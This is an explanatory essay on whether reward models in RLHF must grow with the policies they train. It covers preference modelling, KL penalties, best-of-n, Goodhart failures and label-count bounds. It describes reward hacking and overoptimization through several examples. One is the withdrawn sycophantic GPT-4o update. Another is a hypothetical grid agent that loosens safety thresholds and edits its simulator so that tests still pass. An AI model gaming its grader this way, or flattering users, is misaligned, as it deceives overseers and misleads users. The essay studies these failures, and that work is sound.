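# Whether reward models must grow in step with the policies they train

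## What a reward model does, and what growing in step would mean

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to make its answers more useful, more accurate or safer. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. For a maths problem or a piece of code, the grader can be a rule or a suite of tests. No such test exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers usually train a second language model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use it as the grader. This second model is called a reward model, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert,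 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

Researchers measure the size of both models in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Developers keep enlarging their policies, and it is not obvious whether the reward model has to grow with them, or how fast.

### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on pairs of answers. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, gives an example in which someone asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the answer that explains the mechanism, and the pair joins thousands of others in the training data.

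To turn such choices into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of the combined strength:

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A neural network naturally outputs numbers that can be negative, so developers write the strength as p = exp(r), where r is the network's score. The formula then becomes

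P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that an annotator prefers answer A. If A leads by 1 point, the probability is 73%, and if A leads by 3, it is 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the annotator chose. A model that scores the chosen answer 2 points ahead has a loss of 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise that answer's score relative to the other's.

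The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A reward of 3.2 therefore has no meaning on its own, and scores from two reward models are not comparable until someone puts them on a common scale. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation that worked early and stayed in use, "not a law of nature". It assumes that a single number captures how good an answer is, so it cannot represent two groups of people who want different things.

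A reward model is usually an existing language model with a small output layer, called a scalar head, attached. The head reads the model's internal state at the end of an answer and returns one number. On a model whose internal state has 4,096 components, the head adds 4,097 parameters to several billion, so the reward model is practically the same size as the language model underneath. Some newer graders, known as generative reward models, have no such head and write their verdict as text, sometimes after reasoning.

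### Optimizing against the score

Once trained, the reward model supplies the reward, as the environment does in ordinary reinforcement learning. The rules of chess define what counts as winning, but in RLHF developers estimate what counts as a good response from people's choices, so the reward includes any errors in that estimate.

One round of training goes as follows. The developers draw a prompt from a dataset and the policy writes an answer. The reward model reads both and returns a score. An algorithm, often one named Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then changes the policy's parameters slightly, so that answers scoring better than expected become more probable. The next round starts from the changed policy. Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the policy from drifting too far, and the quantity they maximize is then

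average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

where β is a number the developers choose.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Each answer the trained policy writes has a ratio, which is the probability the trained policy gives that answer divided by the probability the starting policy gave it. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio, measured in nats. It is zero when nothing has changed. At 6 nats, the trained policy's answers are on (geometric) average about 400 times more likely than they were before training. Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses its square root, d.

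Best-of-n is a simpler way to apply a grader, and it leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The policy writes n answers to the same prompt, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. The selected answers still follow a different distribution from the starting policy's, and the KL divergence between the two is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 0.6 nats with 4 samples, about 5.9 with 1,000, and about 10 with 60,000. Each extra nat requires nearly three times as many samples, so best-of-n stays close to the starting policy. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the winning answers, a method called rejection sampling. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL is a fair measure for comparing runs of one method but a poor one for comparing the two methods.

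### When the score and the quality part company

Suppose many people ask a chatbot how to descale a kettle. A twenty-word answer leaves out the quantities. An eighty-word answer includes them, along with a reminder to rinse, and annotators prefer it. The longer answer tends to be better across thousands of such comparisons, so the reward model learns to reward length itself. Reinforcement learning then makes the answers longer, which helps users up to about a hundred words. Training continues because the score is still rising, and by four hundred words the answer includes material users don't need, such as a history of limescale.

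The proxy reward is the score that training pushes up. Developers care about the true quality of the answers, which they cannot measure directly during training. In experiments, researchers instead use a reference score called the gold reward. Asking people to judge every version of a policy would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Its scores determined the preference labels used to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, which served as proxies. The researchers could then track both scores as training went on. The gold reward is still a stand-in for true quality, and a policy that scores well on it might not produce answers that people like.

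Overoptimization occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. It differs from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* that an overoptimized policy has become better at earning the proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, and that the fault is in what the proxy measures. Exploitation is reward that a policy gains through the grader's errors rather than through better answers. In the kettle example, all the reward for the words on limescale is exploitation.

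Singhal and Xu (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined three RLHF settings and found that longer answers accounted for most of the improvement in reward. Training with a reward model that scored only length reproduced most of the downstream gains. The relation between length and reward need not be linear. Earlier corrections usually assumed that length earned a constant amount of unearned reward per word, but *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a method that fits a curve instead.

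Flattery can work in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that agreed with nearly anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert, the training had included a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had overpowered the main rewards. The offline benchmarks looked good. Some expert testers had noticed that the model "felt off", but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

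Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, considers the problem unavoidable wherever the reward comes from a learned model. Even if that is right, the size of the reward model might still affect how far a policy can move before gold reward starts to fall. A reward model can go wrong because it is too limited to represent people's preferences, or because it has fitted accidental patterns in its training data. Extra parameters most directly address the first cause.

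### Three questions that sound like one

People who say that reward models must "scale with" policies may have any of three claims in mind.

To test whether a larger reward model helps a given policy, researchers hold the policy fixed and vary the reward model. Most of the evidence has this form. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against their whole range of proxy reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar comparison at a more practical scale, with one 7-billion-parameter policy and several reward models. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by producing longer outputs, while with a 72-billion-parameter one, output lengths stayed much more stable.

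*Does a larger policy need a larger grader?* A larger grader may be better for policies of every size, just as an experienced driving examiner will mark every candidate more accurately than a novice. It does not follow that larger policies need larger graders. A larger policy might need one because it can produce a wider variety of answers, some of which may trigger errors in the grader that a smaller policy would never have reached. But a larger policy also starts from better answers, so its developers may need less optimization to get what they want, and may stop before the errors matter. Testing these explanations takes experiments that vary the size of the policy, and preferably of the grader too. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and briefly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied both and found that graders larger than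 the policy could still bring gains, which leaves open whether larger policies need larger graders.

*Does the grader's share of compute stay constant?* Suppose larger policies do need larger graders. The grader might have to grow as fast as the policy, or much more slowly, and the consequences are quite different. Write P for the policy's parameters and G for the number of grader parameters the policy needs, and suppose that G grows as a power of P:

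G = c × P^g

If a grader has c × P^g parameters, where P is the number of policy parameters and c is a constant, then the ratio of grader size to policy size is c × P^(g − 1). This ratio is the same for every policy when g = 1 and shrinks as policies grow when g is below 1. At g = 0.5, for example, a policy 100 times larger needs a grader only 10 times larger.

| Exponent g | Growth in the grader when the policy grows 100-fold | Size ratio afterwards |
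|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1/100 of what it was |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 1/10 of what it was |
| 0.75 | 32-fold | about 1/3 of what it was |
| 1 | 100-fold | unchanged |
| 1.25 | 316-fold | about 3 times what it was |

"Needs" can be defined in more than one way. A researcher could require that gold reward peaks at the same KL divergence for every policy, or that the gap between proxy and gold reward at the end of training stays the same size. These standards may not give the same g, and g would also change if developers optimized their larger policies harder, as they may well do.

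The grader's compute share, its fraction of the computation in a training run, depends on how much text it reads and writes as well as on its size. If the amounts of text stay in proportion as the models grow, the compute share follows the size ratio and tends towards zero whenever g is below 1. A small grader can still take a large share if it reasons at length before each verdict.

### Why the exponent matters to people outside engineering

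Interest in g comes partly from an old worry about competition between agents with different aims. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagined a future population in which some agents keep the activities that people value for their own sake, such as humour, friendship and play, while others drop everything that does not help them compete. The first group could lose without shrinking, if its share of the world's wealth steadily declined.

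Whether this happens depends on how the computation needed for rich values scales. Suppose two systems of equal size grow by reinvesting their computation. One has a simple aim that takes almost no computation to hold, and the other uses 5% of its computation to represent and apply a complicated set of values. If that share stays at 5%, the second system will be about half the size of the first once the first has grown a millionfold, and a quarter of the size after a trillionfold, with the gap still widening. If the computation needed for values instead grows only as the square root of the system's size (g = 0.5), the second system falls about 10% behind early on and stays there, because the share soon becomes negligible. The simple system's growth advantage therefore lasts if the share stays constant but fades if it shrinks. This example assumes, crudely, that growth depends only on the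 computation left over, but the contrast does not depend on the particular numbers.

There are reasons to think that complex goals take up much of a system's capacity, and reasons to doubt it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, noted that complex motivations take up memory, so a very unintelligent system might be unable to have them. He added that an agent has a reason to discard part of its goals if storing that part takes a lot of memory relative to the chance that it will ever matter. Both points weaken as memory becomes plentiful. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives a strong version of the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently, in which pursuing a goal is no harder than the computational difficulty of the goal itself. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training, thought the differences in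 simplicity between goals were plausibly very small relative to a model's total capacity.

The burden might even fall on the agent with the crude goal. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that an agent devoted to paperclips has to keep translating "paperclip" into its changing understanding of physics, and may lose to rivals that value intelligence directly. That argument favours agents that pursue intelligence, but not agents with humane values in particular.

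### Grader size and the cost of holding goals

The size of a reward model doesn't show how much capacity a policy needs for the values it learns, because the reward model is a training tool. After training, the policy normally goes into use without it, and whatever the reward taught is spread through the policy's own parameters. The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* contrasts this with a planner that keeps its model of the world, its search procedure and its reward function separate, so that the reward function could be measured or replaced on its own. Policies that learn directly from reward have no separate reward function, which is partly why they take less computation to run. Carlsmith likewise doubts that a model must have a "goal slot" whose contents training could replace while leaving the rest intact.

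A reward model of 70 billion parameters does not imply a policy that devotes 70 billion parameters to its values, because most of the grader's capacity presumably goes on understanding what it reads. Knowing some physics helps the grader prefer the answer about Rayleigh scattering, but the policy needs the same physics to write that answer. By this reasoning, the grader's size overstates the capacity the policy needs for its values. It could also understate it, since a grader may score only finished answers, while a deployed agent has to apply its values at every step of a long task. The comparison is closer if developers run best-of-n in the finished product, because the system then needs the grader's computation on every request to keep its behaviour in line with what it was built to reward.

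## What theory predicts about imperfect graders and stronger optimization

Whether a larger policy needs a larger grader depends partly on the kind of mistakes the grader makes. Some mistakes only waste a fixed fraction of the training effort. Others hardly matter until the policy starts writing answers unlike those the grader learned from, after which more training makes the answers worse.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four types. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In a regressional failure, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it. In an extremal failure, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In a causal failure,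 someone changes the measure directly without affecting the goal, like a teacher who alters the grades. In an adversarial failure, another agent exploits the measure for its own aims. Gao and colleagues explained their results mainly by regressional and extremal effects. They expected causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their data, and thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies.

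### Noise in the score

Suppose the proxy reward of an answer is its gold reward X plus independent random noise Z, and both follow a normal distribution. An answer with a high proxy reward probably has a high gold reward, but it probably also had some luck with the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The expected result is

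expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where both gains start from the average answer and Var stands for variance. The fraction is the slope of the best straight line for predicting gold reward from proxy reward. Gao and colleagues proved the formula exactly for normal noise, and approximately for noise that stays within a narrow range.

If Var(X) is 1 and Var(Z) is 0.25, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then 1.6 points better in expectation, and one that scores 5 points above average is 4 points better. With a much noisier grader, where Var(Z) is 4, only 20% of the gain would be real. The fraction is always positive and does not depend on how hard developers optimize, so if this were the only kind of error, expected gold reward would keep rising in a straight line with proxy reward. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall,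 however, and concluded that either another Goodhart effect was at work or the noise broke the formula's assumptions. They attributed the initial loss of slope in their fitted curves to noise and the later downward bend mostly to extremal effects.

A larger grader presumably has less noise. Halving Var(Z) to 0.125 would raise the real share of the gain from 80% to 89%, whatever the size of the policy. But the policy can also affect this share through Var(X), the spread in quality among its answers to a prompt. Suppose a stronger policy's answers are all fairly good, so that Var(X) is only 0.25. With the original grader, half of the proxy gain would be real, and restoring the share to 80% would require cutting the noise variance to 0.0625, a quarter of its original value. A better policy could therefore need a more accurate grader even if it never exploits the grader. On harder prompts, though,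 the spread may not shrink.

### Answers outside the training range

The kettle example from earlier involves an extremal failure. Suppose the gold reward of an answer with w words is

gold = w − w²/200

which peaks at 100 words. If every answer in the training data has between 20 and 80 words, the straight line 8 + 0.5w matches the gold reward to within 5 points over that whole range. A grader that had learned this line would look accurate on any test with answers of similar length. At 100 words its score is 58 and the gold reward is 50. At 400 words its score is 208 and the gold reward is −400.

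Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In what they call model insufficiency, the learned relationship is too simple, like the straight line here. In a regime change, the relationship itself is different in the new region, so even a perfect fit to the old data would not help. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance.

This difference affects whether a larger grader would help. A larger grader could learn the curve instead of the line if the data were precise enough to show the slight bend between 20 and 80 words. Extra parameters alone would do little about a regime change, because the data don't cover the region beyond it. Developers would need fresh labels on the new answers. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds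 that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

### Errors with heavy tails

Noise alone can also cancel the gains if its distribution is heavy-tailed. Very large errors almost never occur under a normal distribution, but a heavy-tailed one produces them often enough that the highest scores mostly reflect luck. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analysed a measure that equals the goal plus an error. They found only a weak Goodhart effect when the error was normally distributed. When the error followed a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal became negatively correlated among the top scores.

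Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether the usual KL penalty stops policies from exploiting errors in the proxy reward. It does if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. Under those conditions, the optimal policy's quality grows without bound as developers relax the penalty. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an enormous average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet are no better than it in true quality.

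Such a policy is easy to construct. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t², so that one answer in a trillion scores above a million. A new policy that gives such answers once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average score at least 10 points higher. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.00015 nats because so few answers have changed, so a KL penalty would do little to discourage the change.

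Kwa and colleagues then looked at two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 answers from a chat model, which suggests light tails. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous. Samples of that size provide little evidence about one-in-a-trillion events. The researchers thought that future sources of reward might well have heavy tails and that independence was unlikely to hold in practice. This matters because independent heavy-tailed noise only returns quality to its starting level, while a fall below that level requires errors that favour worse answers, as in the length example.

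### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

The arguments so far take the grader's errors as given, but developers can reduce them by collecting more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of labels can support.

In their model there is a large universe of possible answers, and each answer has an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p. Before anyone sees the prompt, an annotator compares M pairs of answers. The starting policy picks answers without regard to quality, so its expected gold reward is μ. The trained policy can use all the labels, but its KL divergence from the starting policy cannot exceed K. Aouad and colleagues proved that its expected gain over μ is at most

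σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

with a natural logarithm. Whichever of the two quantities in the braces is smaller sets the limit, and each has its own proof.

The limit from K uses a standard inequality about moving from one probability distribution to another. For any quantity, the average under the new distribution is at most the KL divergence between the two, plus the logarithm of the average of the quantity's exponential under the old one. Aouad and colleagues applied this to t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the starting policy the rewards are normal, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

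gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This bound holds for every t and is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Two nats of KL therefore allow a gain of at most 2σ, and eight nats allow at most 4σ.

M limits the gain because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers. The labels carry no information about any other answer, whose expected reward stays at μ, so a policy can gain only by choosing among the labelled ones. On average, at most 2pM of those are admissible for a given prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact quality could only pick the best, and the expected maximum of N normal draws exceeds their mean by at most about σ√(2 log N). The extra 1 inside the logarithm allows for the option of gaining nothing.

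With p = 1, the data limit grows very slowly:

| Comparisons M | Largest possible gain | KL divergence at which the data limit takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 12.2 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 14.5 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 5.8σ | 16.8 nats |

Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 9%. Each tenfold increase supports only 2.3 more nats of optimization, so the number of comparisons has to grow exponentially with K. Moving from 6 nats to 10 takes about 55 times as many comparisons. The probability p represents how well labels collected for some prompts carry over to others, and a low p lowers the limit. With p = 0.001, 100,000 comparisons support a gain of only 3.3σ.

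Aouad and colleagues constructed a scheme that nearly reaches this ceiling. The annotator picks about √(2M) answers and compares every pair among them, so 100,000 comparisons give a complete ranking of 447 answers. Given a prompt, the policy samples up to e^K admissible answers from this set and returns the one that ranks highest. When K and M are both large, the gain approaches σ√(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is smaller than the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2. The pattern also holds with realistic label noise. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss from ranking answers by their share of wins shrinks towards zero as the set grows.

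The bound has no term for the size of the policy. A larger policy can affect the bound only through K, if its developers optimize it harder; through σ, if its answers vary more or less in quality; and possibly through p. A policy 100 times larger, with the same KL divergence and the same spread in quality, would need no more labels. The bound has no term for the size of the grader either, because the ceiling applies to any method of using the labels. The result is therefore compatible with an exponent g of zero, but it does not establish one, since a real grader needs enough parameters to use its labels well and the theory does not account for that.

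### The experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-log formula in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with larger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, supplied the gold rewards. The proxies started as pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs, which made 300,000 comparisons. They trained ten proxies in each setting on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts as the number of comparisons grew.

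They then optimized against every proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each, using two methods. The first was best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats of KL divergence. The second, exponential tilting, reweights the same answers so that higher-scoring ones become more probable, which approximates the best policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could find. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any level of optimization, and they fitted a curve of the form a + b√(log M) to these maxima.

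For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, the fit had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a curve in √M and 0.571 for a straight line in M. With noiseless labels, R² was 0.989 for the middle proxy under both methods, and about 0.97 for the largest. The researchers added noise by drawing labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. With these noisy labels, R² was between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller proxies.

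The results support slow, logarithmic growth more firmly than they support the square root of log M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve in plain log M did about as well as the square root, and slightly better with noisy labels. The square root fitted clearly better only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Log M only doubles over this range, from 6.4 to 12.6, so the two curves have nearly the same shape.

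The experiment has other limits as a test of the theory. Every fit had two free constants, a and b, so the fits tested the shape of the curve but not the predicted size of the gain. The theory assumes normally distributed gold rewards, but they were visibly skewed on the four prompts the researchers examined. The evaluation answers also never appeared in the training comparisons. In the theory, a grader has no information about such answers, so it cannot help choose among them. The real proxies could, because a pretrained language model generalizes from one prompt to the next. Grader size probably matters here, since a larger pretrained model tends to learn more from the same labels. R² does not measure this effect, because it would be just as high if a larger proxy achieved twice the gain. The policy always had 4 billion parameters, so the experiment did not test whether policy size is really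 irrelevant.

### Objectives that someone must write in advance

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, used a similar set-up and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They studied consequentialist objectives, which reward an agent for outcomes regardless of how it brought them about. A designer gives the agent a proxy for the true reward function, which could come from code, a written constitution or a reward model. The agent then learns which outcomes each of its possible policies would produce, and carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. For the proxy to carry a given number of bits of information about the true reward, the designer must send the agent at least that many bits.

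Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The first is the value of a policy chosen in complete ignorance, such as a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is the value of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary objective, as when a superintelligent robot maximizes the output of a randomly initialized network. They expect the second to be far worse, because a world rearranged to maximize a random function may look nothing like the present one. They count a result as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the two benchmarks.

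Their main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they reveal nothing about which outcomes are attainable. The agent can then meet the safety threshold on average only if

bits ≥ (1/a) × D(s, b)

Here s is the threshold, and b is slightly above the average value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. D(s, b) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one that does so with probability b. Each outcome has an average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The attainability a is the highest of these averages.

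The proof is simplest when every outcome is either safe or unsafe. It divides the outcomes at random into 1/a groups and assumes that only one group turns out to be attainable. The designer does not know which, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in many of the groups. Raising the chance that a group's top outcome is safe from b to s takes at least D(s, b) bits. The groups are independent, so the bits required for each group add up. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan that lists enough safe outcomes for one of them to be possible.

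The size of the requirement depends heavily on b. If s is 0.5, b is 0.001 and a is one in a million, the requirement is about 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for a coding agent that manages an energy grid. They suppose that specifying one outcome, a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the plan would need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts only the bits needed to separate safe outcomes from unsafe ones. That takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare among those an arbitrary objective would favour.

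The theorem concerns an agent that already optimizes perfectly, so it does not show how the requirement grows with capability. Marklund and colleagues also prove a result for weaker agents, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information about the true reward, however small, there is a proxy and a level of optimization at which the agent does better than it could with no information, provided some of the policies that are best without information can turn out better than others. They do not describe how the requirement changes between a weak agent that needs almost no specification and a perfect one that may need an enormous amount. In the formula, greater power over the world has opposing effects on the requirement. A more powerful agent could bring about any particular outcome more reliably, which raises a and shortens the contingency plan. It would also do more damage in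 pursuit of an arbitrary objective, which lowers b and increases the information needed for each entry.

Both papers limit how much an agent can gain from the information its designers supply, but they make different assumptions about outcomes that information doesn't cover. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, an unlabeled answer has the same expected reward as the starting policy's answers, so picking one by mistake does no harm on average. Marklund and colleagues assume that most outcomes are much worse than doing nothing. The first assumption seems more realistic for a chatbot answering questions, and the second may be more realistic for an agent that controls a power grid.

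Two more assumptions separate the theorem from RLHF as developers practise it. First, the designer must fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, while RLHF developers often collect new labels on the current policy's answers and so learn which answers are attainable. Marklund and colleagues call this kind of updating a promising mitigation that their theory does not cover. Second, the theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning one reward gives no information about the others. They relaxed this assumption by grouping similar outcomes into cells with a single reward, and showed that the requirement can stay just as large if the cells themselves are independent and hard to attain. The theorem would not apply to a reward function with a short complete description, because the designer could send that description. Much of the case for small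 graders depends on the older question of whether human preferences have a short description.

### Whether judging takes less capacity than acting

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the best-known argument that a reward function can be simpler than a policy that optimizes it. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is about inferring the reward function an expert seems to be optimizing from the expert's behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, quotes their claim that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In chess, for example, the definition of checkmate fits in a paragraph, while a program that plays well needs a large network or a great deal of search. A reward function also stays valid under changes that break a policy. A driver has the same goals on a wet road but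 needs to steer differently.

The field tends to assume the succinctness claim more than it tests it, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list it as a presupposition. How succinct a reward function is depends on the terms available for writing it. Some of Ng and Russell's algorithms treat the reward as a weighted sum of given features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the kerb. A reward model's scalar head also computes a weighted sum of features, but the rest of the network has to compute those features from raw text. So the succinctness claim may well be true of the head without implying much about the network beneath it. Whether that network must grow with the policy depends on whether a small model can understand what a large one writes.

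Ng and Russell also characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and there are usually many. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Reward functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well can therefore score unseen behaviour differently, and optimization may lead the policy there.

The other argument for small graders is that checking is easier than producing. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Similarly, a team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. The argument holds only when the property developers care about is easy to test. That is true of sudoku, but a visitor to a website can confirm that the pages load without learning whether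 the code has security holes. Computer scientists widely believe that solutions to some problems are easier to check than to find, but their standard examples belong to a class defined by having solutions that are easy to check, so the belief doesn't carry over to essays or business plans.

Help from another model might let people check work they couldn't check alone. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a large code base, where people are poor at finding bugs but can much more easily confirm one that a model has pointed out. This makes the human's job easier, but the grader as a whole may not be smaller, because it now includes the model that searches for bugs, which has to understand the code well enough to find them.

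The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces a broad disagreement about AI to whether solutions are generally easy to check. Its writer guesses that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks they are, which would make delegating work to AI systems viable almost everywhere. The writer does not share that view, but says that if he did, the rest of his views on AI would be much like Christiano's.

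A separate objection is that a larger policy could need a larger grader even if typical answers are easy to check and the definition of a good answer never changes. A policy needs to produce only one good answer and can keep to topics and styles it handles well, but the grader has to correctly score every answer the policy might reach, because training can exploit a single overrated kind of answer. A larger policy can reach a wider range of answers. In the energy grid example, Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. It relaxes the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A weaker agent would earn its reward honestly or not at all, so a grader that uses only outages and test results would be accurate for that agent but wrong for the stronger one.

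The objection applies only to errors that the policy can reach in training, and it may not reach all of them. Kwa and colleagues used an automated search to find token sequences that their 7-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. These sequences were so improbable that a policy giving the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats. Its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Changing the policy's ordinary answers by the same KL divergence would have raised reward far more, so reinforcement learning is unlikely to push the policy toward such sequences.

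If the starting policy gives a certain kind of overrated answer with probability q, a policy that always gives such answers has a KL divergence of −log q from it. For a one-in-a-million answer that is 13.8 nats, and best-of-1,000 would find such an answer on only about one prompt in a thousand. If a larger policy starts with the same q, the same grader should fail at about the same KL divergence, so the policy's size is no reason to enlarge the grader. If the larger policy is a thousand times more likely to write such answers, perhaps because it has learned how to sound authoritative or how test suites work, the KL divergence halves to 6.9 nats and gold reward should peak at a lower KL divergence. Larger policies may also become less likely to produce the nonsense that fools a weak grader, in which case the peak would come at a higher KL divergence.

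## The 2022 experiments with a synthetic gold reward

Most research on reward model size starts from experiments that Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI published in October 2022. Developers already knew that training too long against a reward model could make answers worse, but nobody had measured the effect carefully.

### The set-up

The 6-billion-parameter gold model, which stood in for human judges, came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that used human preferences to train language models to follow instructions. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most of the experiments. Gao and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate answers that people had written to a broad range of instructions.

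The policy then wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs. The answer with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one, so the labels had none of the disagreement that human annotators show. The researchers trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 pairs and kept 10,000 to test them. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, after the researchers excluded two smaller ones that did little better than guessing. All the models used the GPT-3 architecture, and the reward models had a scalar head.

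Gao and colleagues put the reward models on a common scale by shifting each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaling the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

They optimized against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-n. The PPO runs mostly used default settings and had no KL penalty, and best-of-n used up to 60,000 samples per prompt. To save computation, they estimated the result for every n from one pool of answers. Suppose the pool contains three answers, ranked by proxy score. The top answer wins two of the three possible pairs and the middle answer wins one, so the expected gold reward of best-of-2 is two-thirds of the top answer's gold reward plus one-third of the middle answer's. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the general version of this weighting.

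For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated KL divergence from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) later proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though much of the literature had treated it as exact. In the paper's simplest counterexample, a model can give only two answers, each half the time, so the KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the policy almost never writes the same answer twice, which is a reasonable assumption for a paragraph but less so for a one-word reply. Gao and colleagues may therefore have overstated the KL divergence somewhat at the largest n. This should matter little when comparing reward models, because the same policy wrote the answers for all of them.

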